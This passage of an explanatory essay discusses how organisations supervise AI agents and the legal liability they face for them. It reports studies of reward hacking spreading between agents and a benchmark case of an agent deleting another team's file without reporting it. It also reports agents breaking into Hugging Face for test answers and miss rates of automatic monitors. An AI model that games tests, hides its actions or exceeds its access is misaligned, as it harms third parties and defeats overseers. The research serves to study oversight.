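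People trained to evaluate AI output can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered this skill. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors averaged 73.3%, while the others averaged 84.9%. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

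In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI system's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the system was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought no citation supported the system, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought one did. There were few such cases, but they suggest that reading the sources, as a careful supervisor is supposed to do, may make a wrong answer more convincing.

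Other experiments are more encouraging. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system strongly influenced inexperienced readers but did not change how often very experienced ones called a scan unremarkable, though only nine people took part. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), wrong AI answers misled pathologists in 12 of 5,264 observations. The system was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so about one in ten of its wrong answers misled a pathologist. The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on the software's accuracy as well as the reviewer's alertness.

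### Approving an AI agent's work

Doctors in these experiments had to form their own opinion, but someone who supervises an AI agent often sees only finished work that looks fine. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew the programming language Python to each complete six tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. In another two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

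Participants readily noticed the visible failures but fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects. They rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases they missed. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in tasks that came right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. A record of how long a reviewer spent is therefore better evidence of care than the reviewer's own confidence.

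Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

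To test whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in an artificial environment, and an engineer with access to a customer's database might read more carefully. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline over a session, because the testers had equally little to lose at the start.

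Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. But experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (each stretch of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for people who have had around 10 sessions. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, since users supplied a correction or missing technical context in about a third of interruptions. However, the data don't show how many errors users caught, and experienced users may interrupt more because an agent that nobody checks in advance needs more correction later.

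Researchers know much less about work outside programming. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is either controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual argument. Few studies follow people who approve refunds or reject job applicants as their daily work.

### The Uber test driver

Supervisors can face serious consequences when they miss something. On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary, but she was looking down toward her phone, which was playing a video. Federal investigators, quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News, found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path.

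Uber had made the accident more likely. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the accident, the company had cut safety drivers to one per test car, and that its self-driving unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its improved software would have recognized Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

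The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor oversight of its drivers contributed to it.

Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offense, and received three years of supervised probation.

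The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a complex automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control over it, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

The term fits Vasquez only partly. She could have braked, and she chose to look at her phone. But people find it hard to stay alert while watching a machine they rarely have to correct, and Uber could have planned for that by, for example, keeping a second person in the car or checking its drivers' attention during each trip.

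Using a human reviewer as a crumple zone, who takes the blame for an AI system's error, protects a company's reputation, and perhaps its managers, better than it protects the company from paying compensation. An injured person may even be better off if the reviewer was obviously careless, because the employer is then vicariously liable for the reviewer's negligence.

### Rules that ask for the impossible

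Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in a 2022 article that requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. He reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, so the policies legitimize software that agencies should not be using. Suppose a state wants to use software to decide who loses disability benefits, and the public objects that the software makes too many mistakes. The state adds a caseworker who must approve each decision. This makes the objection less persuasive, even though the software is no better and the caseworker approves nearly everything. When someone discovers a mistake, the agency can blame the caseworker.

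Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the plan. Utah's trial of Doctronic partly follows this approach, but its published results do not include a test of the after-the-fact review planned for the later phases.

Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, a commentary in the Digest of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, that when a regulator requires a task that people cannot reliably perform, it is "effectively mandating a breach of duty". An organization subject to such a rule would breach its duty just by operating the system, because nobody can provide the required control. For example, a hospital might buy a diagnostic tool because it detects patterns that doctors cannot see, and then have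 to ask doctors to verify its findings.

This argument is strong against a rule that requires a person to catch every error or check every output. It is weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because a reviewer who misses what any careful reviewer would have missed has not been negligent. People do catch some errors. Participants in the Python study fixed about 39% of the silent defects, and those who called themselves advanced programmers fixed 57%. The deployer, unlike the reviewer, can also redesign the job or decide not to use the system.

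Htin relies on that choice. Under the commentary's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. For instance, a judge using a risk-scoring tool might have to write down their reasoning before seeing the score. Staff would also practice on cases where the system fails, as pilots practice for equipment failures.

### Supervising without reading everything

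The most common reply to Green and Htin is that a supervisor doesn't need to spot every error personally. An organization can limit what an AI agent is able to do, check its actions with software, review a sample of them, and make mistakes easy to undo. Evidence for these methods is promising but uneven.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested limits that users set on AI agents. Yan had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions. When an AI model approved the routine actions and sent the rest to the user, people blocked 53.9%.

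A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, mainly because 114 of its 140 rules were "ask". When the assistant asked, people approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. The "never" rules stopped all 31 actions they covered, but participants wrote only 16 such rules.

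An organization could set such limits centrally instead of leaving them to each employee. A limit works only if the software correctly identifies which actions it covers. In the simulation, Yan had sorted the actions by hand. In a separate test, an AI model that sorted software tools into categories would have let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped. A limit on the account itself is more dependable. If PocketOS's token had been unable to delete live data, the command would have failed no matter how the AI agent or anyone else classified it.

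Automatic checks did much better than people in Anthropic's experiment. The company's check, which uses an AI model to review each action, blocked 937 (89.0%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed. Requiring both would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked to just 89.6%, and would have meant all those interruptions.

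The check did worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 actions in which an AI agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, while it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warns that the check does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems. An imperfect check can still help reviewers by turning silent errors into visible ones, the kind that people in the Python study noticed.

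Organizations can save human attention for the actions that can't be reversed. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions that AI agents took through its public interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would need about eight approvals, and a reviewer could spend several minutes on each. However, an AI model classified the actions, and an action that is reversible for a company may not be reversible for its customer. The retailer in the refund example could recover the money it sent to the wrong account, but the first customer's rent payment would still have failed.

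People can still improve the work of AI agents. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies of three systems in which AI agents did better work when a person could steer them than when they worked alone. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human caught only 12% to 26% of the errors that one group of AI agents made. But the agents often found problems in code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. A person may add more by looking for errors that software tends to miss than by repeating the software's checks.

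*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an AI agent's errors from its outputs alone, and that no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions the agent might take. It concludes that agents must be supervised while they work. An automatic check can do this at the agent's speed, but a monthly review of sampled work comes too late.

### Cheating that spreads between AI agents

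Supervision becomes harder when AI agents learn from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents on programming problems. Each problem had one faulty test that correct code failed. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or dishonestly by writing code designed to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

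Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat. With an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that saw these cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, still cheated. That reviewer would probably reject the copied cheats too, but a reviewer that missed 17% of violations would let some through, and they would then appear in the record as accepted.

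Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors, and planted one cheater in each network. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. A supervisor who checked 20 of the 256 agents at random at the start would miss the single cheater about 92% of the time. Once 30% of the agents were cheating, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include a cheater, but by then dozens of agents would have submitted bad work.

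When honest agents in the network posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% instead of 30%. Starting with a fresh agent also reduced cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record. A deployer that catches an AI agent cheating should therefore consider removing the bad work from shared files and restarting the agents that saw it, as well as rejecting the work.

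The results may not apply to every AI agent or task. All the problems involved programming, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and no agent cheated on the networks' second problem. Results also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than a rival did. A deployer that plans to run AI agents in teams would have to test them that way, because most of the models that cheated after seeing a teammate do it had rarely cheated alone.

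## Which parts of the human rules carry over to AI agents

A deployer can restart an AI agent that has started to cheat. Supervision rules written for people include no such measure because they assume that a person does the work, and some regimes rely on that assumption more than others.

| Regime | Who answers | Is fault needed? | Main defense | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firms | Managers, supervisors and lawyers who sign filings | Yes, a lack of reasonable effort or inquiry | Sensible measures and careful supervision | Professional discipline or court sanctions |
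| Brokerage firms | The firm | Yes, a weak or neglected system | Reasonable procedures that the firm followed | Fines, censure or suspension |
| Boards in Delaware | Directors | Yes, bad faith | A good-faith effort to oversee risks | Damages, usually paid to the company |
| Medicine | The careless clinician or supervisor, and usually the employer | Yes, by a clinician or supervisor | Competent care | Damages |
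| Employers | The employer | Only by the employee | The employee took care, acted outside the scope of employment or was not an employee | Damages |
| Nondelegable duties | Whoever holds the duty | Usually only by whoever did the work | Everyone who did the work took care | Damages |
| AI statutes in the EU and Colorado | Deployers and developers | A breach of a listed duty | Compliance | Fines, once the duties apply |

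Law firms, brokerage firms and boards can defend themselves by showing that they supervised well enough, but employers and holders of nondelegable duties cannot. The AI statutes mostly spell out a duty to supervise, so a reason for that duty is usually also a reason for the statutes.

### A license and someone to sue

A doctor who supervises a physician assistant can rely partly on the assistant's license. An AI agent usually has no license, so the deployer has to find out for itself what the agent can do. The lack of a license strengthens the case for a duty to supervise, but it doesn't affect vicarious liability, which also covers unlicensed shop clerks, or nondelegable duties, which apply however well qualified the contractor is.

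The lack of a worker to sue matters more for vicarious liability and nondelegable duties than for the duty to supervise. A shop clerk could rarely pay a large award, so an injured customer loses little when software replaces the clerk. If software replaces an insured doctor or courier, the customer can lose a real source of compensation. The need to compensate victims is therefore a stronger reason for both doctrines when an AI agent does the work, though courts have not yet extended vicarious liability to an AI agent's own mistakes. The duty to supervise serves the same purpose as before, but more victims will have to rely on it.

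### Fear of dismissal

Employees take some care without being made to, because they want to keep their jobs. Kolt doubts that this kind of incentive works on AI agents, quoting Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer could train an agent to value its own money, but the agent might then put its own finances ahead of its user's. An agent trained to value its freedom might resist being shut down.

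Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence, not motivation. For example, threatening to replace an AI customer service agent will not teach it an unfamiliar returns policy.

Because an AI agent lacks this fear, the deployer has to get the same care through testing, limits and checks. This strengthens the case for a duty to supervise, and also for vicarious liability as a deterrent, because the law can put pressure only on the people and companies behind the agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that a single agent working at machine speed already exceeds what one responsible person can control, and that the agent may create others. Pressure on that person will achieve little unless the organization also slows or limits its agents. Nondelegable duties change less, because the supplier that replaces a human contractor still fears losing customers.

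### Tiredness and correction

An AI agent does not get tired, so a deployer has less reason to check its work late in the day, which slightly weakens the case for close supervision. But the people who approve its actions do get tired, as Anthropic's testers showed when they refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session. Tiredness does not affect the other two doctrines, since an employer is liable for a careless act whether or not the employee was tired.

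Correcting an AI agent also differs from correcting an employee. A manager who tells a clerk that he was wrong to refuse a refund on a sale item can expect him to remember. An AI agent told the same thing may repeat the mistake with the next customer unless someone changes its instructions, stored notes or underlying model, but one such change can quickly correct every copy of the agent.

A known error is better evidence of a lasting fault in an AI agent than in a person. This matters for negligent supervision, which depends on what the employer knew or should have known. A retailer that sees its agent misread a returns rule and changes nothing has little excuse if the agent misreads it again. Vicarious liability and nondelegable duties can cover the first mistake as well as later ones, so the case for them does not depend on whether the worker learns.

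### Errors that every copy repeats

Suppose 50 clerks share 10,000 refunds a month equally, and each has a 2% chance of misunderstanding a new returns rule. On average, one clerk gets it wrong and mishandles 200 refunds. The retailer then replaces them with 50 copies of one AI agent, which also has a 2% chance of misunderstanding the rule. The average is still 200 mishandled refunds a month, but now the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

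Real copies may not agree this perfectly, because they see different conversations. But Kolt cites researchers who point out that a company can copy a trained system as often as it likes and use it with billions of people. Many deployers may also rely on the same model, so one fault could affect competing shops in the same week.

Shared errors are also easier to find. If all 50 copies have misunderstood the rule, checking any one refund will reveal it, whereas a single random check has only a 2% chance of picking the work of one mistaken clerk among 50. This strengthens the case for supervision, especially testing before launch, because a small effort can prevent a very large loss. But a second copy of the same agent would be a poor reviewer because it might misunderstand the rule in the same way.

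Shared errors are an argument both for and against extending vicarious liability and nondelegable duties to organizations that deploy AI agents. Compensation is more urgent when an error harms 10,000 customers instead of 200. But both doctrines are easier to justify when the organization can treat accidents as a regular cost or insure against them. A rare error that affects every customer at once could bankrupt a small deployer, and an insurer might face claims from many deployers at the same time.

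### Better records

A deployer can often record everything an AI agent does, while an employer that recorded every keystroke and conversation of its staff would face objections and, in many places, legal limits. Kolt notes that developers can design agents to keep detailed records automatically, and that researchers can run experiments on agents that they could not run on people.

Rerunning an AI agent could help show whether better supervision would have prevented the harm, which is a hard question in supervision cases. If a retailer forgot to tell its agent to confirm the account number, an expert could run the same version 1,000 times with that instruction and 1,000 times without it, which is impossible with a human clerk. But the expert would need the original model version, which a supplier may have withdrawn.

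Ramakrishnan argues that courts don't need to understand a model's inner workings first. Judges already decide cases about human error without fully understanding the brain, and in negligent supervision cases they look at evidence such as training and overall accident rates. Good records therefore make a duty to supervise easier to enforce. They also slightly weaken one practical argument for vicarious liability, that it spares victims from having to prove how an organization managed its work. That argument is still strong for a customer who lost $90 and cannot afford an expert to read the logs.

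### How much organizations use AI agents

Liability for negligence depends mainly on how carefully someone does something, not how often. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store for the scenery. The extra distance puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury call that choice negligent. If drivers were strictly liable for accidents, this driver would have to weigh the scenery against the cost of the extra accidents.

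Strict liability gives organizations a reason not to use AI agents for activities that do more harm than good even when done carefully. Suppose a retailer's agent phones people about old debts and earns an average of $2 per call. Even with reasonable care, wrong numbers and mistaken identities cost other people an average of $3 per call. Under negligence, a careful retailer pays nothing for this harm, so it makes 100,000 calls and earns $200,000 while other people lose $300,000. Under strict liability, it would have to pay the $3, lose $1 per call, and stop calling.

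Activity levels probably matter more for AI agents than for employees. The wages of human callers might have made these calls unprofitable, but software makes each extra call almost free. Vicarious liability already discourages volume somewhat, because an employer that does more business usually pays for more employee mistakes, even if it supervises well. If courts extended the doctrine to AI agents' mistakes, deployers would have a similar reason to limit volume. A nondelegable duty can have the same effect where it applies, but a duty to supervise mostly does not.

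Ramakrishnan disagrees with Gabriel Weil, who argues for strict liability on developers partly because negligence law cannot cover the decision to undertake a dangerous activity. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there at all. A court could likewise find that a company was careless to release a dangerous model, however well the company had tested it.

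That reply is more convincing on whether a deployer should use an AI agent than on how much the deployer should use it. A court could say that nobody should let an untested agent control a hospital's drug pumps, but it could hardly say that 60,000 debt-collection calls were reasonable and 100,000 were not.

Strict liability can also discourage useful activity. Suppose each call also helps the person who answers avoid $5 in late fees owed to someone else. The calls now do more good than harm, but a strictly liable retailer would still stop making them, because it pays for the harm and earns nothing from those savings. Ramakrishnan considers such benefits a major reason to prefer negligence for AI developers, whose models may help many people who never pay the developers.

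He also argues that strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds what a company owns. In one example, a developer has $5 billion in assets and its model could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety program costs $10 million and leaves a 1% risk of that damage, while an advanced program costs $50 million and leaves a 0.5% risk.

The developer can lose only the $5 billion it has. Under strict liability, including the risk of ruin, the basic program costs it $60 million on average and the advanced one costs $75 million, so it would choose the basic program. Under negligence, it would choose the advanced program if a court would accept that program as reasonable care, because it would pay $50 million for the program and owe nothing after a disaster.

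This advantage has limits. In Ramakrishnan's example, a third program costs $200 million and cuts the risk to 0.1%. If the court required that program, a developer interested only in money would still choose the basic one and risk liability. Most deployers will never face losses on this scale, but a small company whose AI agents all repeat one error could be in a similar position.

### Requiring AI agents to obey the law

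O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents should have legal duties of their own, and that the law should not rely mainly on supervisors and lawsuits. They also argue that in high-stakes settings the law should require developers or deployers to ensure that their agents refuse illegal actions.

O'Keefe and colleagues start from a premise of supervision rules, that a human subordinate must obey the law as well as the boss. Under agency law, a legal agent has no duty to follow unlawful instructions and cannot escape personal liability by saying that the principal gave the order. If a manager tells ten debt collectors to threaten people with arrest, some may refuse, resign or call a regulator. An AI agent loyal only to its user, which O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", would make the threats, perhaps thousands of times a day.

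Supervision makes this worse when the supervisor is the one breaking the law, because it gives that person more control over the agent. Lawsuits may come too late or not at all. Victims may not detect what the agent did or be able to prove that it caused their loss, the company may have too little money to pay damages, and legal immunities often protect governments and their officials. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose requiring agents to reach a minimum test score before governments deploy them in the most sensitive roles.

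Proponents of law-following AI compare their proposal to corporate law. Courts can fine a company, but the law also tries to make companies obey it from the start, for example by requiring directors to monitor for violations. Under the proposal, an AI agent would become a "legal actor" with duties but without the full rights of a person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) calls this status the proposal's central innovation.

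O'Keefe made a stronger argument in *Law-Following AI 4* (Cullen, 2022), a blog post he signed with his first name. A court needs a test for whether an AI agent has acted wrongly before it can hold a company vicariously liable for the agent. If the agent can apply that test to its own plans, it would be simpler to train it not to act wrongly at all. An agent that only tries to protect its user from liability could do so by hiding evidence, which would not help an agent that aims to obey the law.

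The idea would help with the midnight booking, because breaking into another company's servers is illegal. It would help much less with a misdirected refund or a missed tumor, because nobody ordered anything illegal and the software made a mistake while doing its job. A legal duty to take care does not make an agent competent. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that even law-abiding agents could do serious harm, because legislators wrote existing laws for people rather than for agents with superhuman speed and scale.

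In August 2025, more than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge, England. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, participants repeatedly raised the concern that giving duties to software could distract from the companies that develop it. Others thought a fair process might require giving an AI agent some rights, such as a right to appeal.

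Participants also disagreed about whether liability would make private companies careful. Insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability will encourage safety only if they can price the risk accurately or help customers reduce it. Insurance does not seem to have done this for cybersecurity. But few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees, who may fear prison or disgrace.

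### Someone must still pay

An AI agent has no money, so a legal duty placed on it can't compensate anyone it harms. Desai and Riedl write that the "real issue" is making the companies behind AI agents responsible for them. O'Keefe and colleagues, who favor placing legal duties on agents, largely agree. In their 2025 article, they describe their proposal as a complement to liability and would still let victims sue the people and companies responsible.

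The two approaches can reinforce each other. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could treat using an AI agent that was not designed to follow the law as an automatic breach of the user's duty of care. If a retailer chose a debt collection AI agent that would threaten people with arrest, a victim could cite that choice as the breach, without proving that anyone at the retailer had ordered the threats or ignored a warning.

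The retailer might instead have bought an agent that passed every test and refused illegal orders for a year, then threatened someone anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that even law-following agents will occasionally break the law, and they treat liability for those violations as a separate question. If the retailer also supervised the agent well, the person threatened would need a liability doctrine that does not depend on the retailer's fault.

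## What courts may require as reasonable oversight

If a retailer claims it supervised its AI agent well, a court must decide what good supervision involves. No leading decision yet sets that standard for deployers, so any list of requirements is a prediction. But courts have often decided how much care a new technology requires, and the methods they used suggest what they will ask about AI agents.

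### How courts set a standard

Courts usually begin with what is customary in the same business. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed storm warnings that other tugs had heard. Few tug companies supplied radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand accepted that custom is normally good evidence of proper care, but wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". Radios were cheap and reasonably reliable, and with the warnings the crews would have kept the barges in shelter.

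A retailer could not excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its rivals lacked it too. Industry custom is also weak evidence for now, because companies have only recently started using AI agents and keep changing how they use them. IMDA's working group generally agreed that a company with too few safeguards in the area it controls would fall below the standard of care. But members found it hard to say how many safeguards are reasonable, since autonomous systems are meant to leave detailed decisions to the software.

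Statutes can fill part of this gap, and Article 26 of the EU's AI Act may do so once it applies. Courts can also consider published guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is a detailed guide for organizations that deploy AI agents, and its May 2026 version draws on feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

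Courts generally treat voluntary guidance as evidence of reasonable care but not as binding. A customer could use IMDA's framework to show that a precaution was well known and that companies had adopted it. The retailer could point out that IMDA also considers continuous human oversight of every task impractical at scale. Outside Singapore, the framework would be better evidence of what deployers could have known than of what local businesses normally do.

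Expert witnesses help a court decide what oversight was reasonable for a particular company. An expert could read the retailer's logs and explain, for example, that a spending limit would have taken an afternoon to set up. But nobody has decades of experience supervising AI agents, and experts may honestly disagree about what a careful deployer does. An expert who works from the retailer's error rates and costs will probably be more persuasive than one who offers only an opinion.

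### The Hand formula

Fifteen years after *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand proposed a way to use such figures. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been away for 21 hours. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone on board, much as a future court may have to decide whether someone should have been watching an AI agent.

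Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). Under his test, leaving out the precaution is negligent if B is less than P × L. Most precautions prevent only some accidents, so it is more useful to compare a precaution's burden with the expected loss it prevents. Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone on the barge during working hours.

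Suppose the retailer's AI agent handles 10,000 refund requests a month, 9,700 small and 300 large. It makes a harmful error in 0.5% of the small refunds, costing the customer an average of £40, and in 2% of the large ones, costing an average of £1,200. Reviewing a refund before payment costs the retailer £1.50 if it is small and £5 if it is large. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors when they are alert and 15% when they are tired.

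| Refunds | Expected loss per month | Cost of reviewing them all | Loss prevented by alert reviewers | Loss prevented by tired reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,700 small | £1,940 | £14,550 | £1,164 | £291 |
| 300 large | £7,200 | £1,500 | £4,320 | £1,080 |

Under the Hand formula, the retailer does not have to review small refunds, because even perfect reviewers would prevent only £1,940 in losses at a cost of £14,550. It does have to review large refunds if its reviewers are alert, because spending £1,500 would prevent £4,320 in losses. If they are tired, the same review would prevent only £1,080 in losses, which is less than it costs.

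The retailer may still have to restrict the AI agent's handling of large refunds. It could program its payment system to reject any large refund from the agent, so that employees have to process these requests from the beginning. Suppose this limit costs £3,000 a month and prevents 80% of the loss, or £5,760. Compared with no precaution at all, it is clearly worth its cost. Compared with review by alert employees, it costs £1,500 more but prevents only £1,440 more of the loss, so the retailer would not have to adopt it. The limit becomes easier to justify as human review becomes less effective.

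Software may also make checks that would be expensive for reviewers to make. A program that compares the account receiving each refund with the account that paid for the order might cost £300 a month and catch half of the errors. It would prevent £970 in losses on small refunds alone. It would also leave reviewers fewer errors to find in large refunds, so a court should judge the precautions together. Alert reviewers who caught 60% of the remaining errors would prevent £2,160 in losses, still more than the £1,500 their work costs.

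Only the retailer is likely to have the figures these calculations need. If it never measured its agent's errors or its reviewers' performance, a court might find that failure careless in itself. US judges usually tell jurors to consider how a reasonable person would act, without giving them a formula. English judges weigh risks against costs but rarely do the arithmetic. The formula is best used to organize an argument about reasonable care.

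It also leaves some people without a remedy. The formula treats a £40 loss as the same for a customer who needs the money for rent and one who barely notices it. With no review or automatic check, errors in small refunds would harm about 48 customers a month, and they could not call the lack of human review negligent. Many would have a better claim in contract, especially where courts do not allow negligence claims for purely economic losses. The calculation matters more when an AI agent can injure people or damage property.

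### Would the precaution have helped?

A customer must also show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented her own loss. If alert reviewers catch 60% of errors, she can argue that a review would more likely than not have caught hers. If they catch only 40%, reviewing large refunds would still be worthwhile, because it would prevent £2,880 in losses for £1,500. But no customer could show from the 40% rate alone that a review would probably have prevented her loss.

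In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares problems of causation in AI cases to those in medical malpractice cases where it is uncertain how treatment affected a patient's recovery. Herbosch thinks existing tort law can deal with AI agents if courts make targeted changes. One possible model is the rule in some US states that compensates patients for a lost chance of recovery. English courts have been unwilling to award such compensation in ordinary medical negligence cases.

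A hard limit makes causation easier to prove. If the payment system would have rejected every large refund from the AI agent, the customer only has to show that an employee handling the refund instead would probably have got it right, not that a reviewer would have noticed the agent's mistake.

### Choosing the AI agent

A deployer's choice of model resembles an employer's choice of worker. As in a negligent hiring claim, a court could ask whether the deployer knew or should have known that the AI agent was unfit for the job, although the claim would be that the deployer carelessly chose a product.

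Deployers increasingly have public test results to consult. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports cheating rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

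Faisal adds that the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so knowing the developer is of some use to a deployer. But models from one developer can differ widely. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, according to Gray Swan. A deployer that checked only whether its model came from a well-known company would miss these differences. A deployer would also need to check again when a supplier changed versions.

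Cheating can harm outsiders as well as the deployer. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were looking for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking, according to *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

Suppose the retailer tells its AI agent to close refund requests within an hour, and the agent meets the target by marking unpaid refunds as paid. A customer could argue that the retailer was careless to choose a model that cheated in 62.8% of public tests when alternatives cheated in about 1%. Her argument would be much weaker if the agent had misread an account number, because a tendency to cheat would not have caused that error. A retailer that chose the model in October 2026 could not have consulted a tracker that launched in December, but it would have less excuse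 for ignoring its results after that. Employers face a similar claim when they keep a worker after learning that the worker poses a danger.

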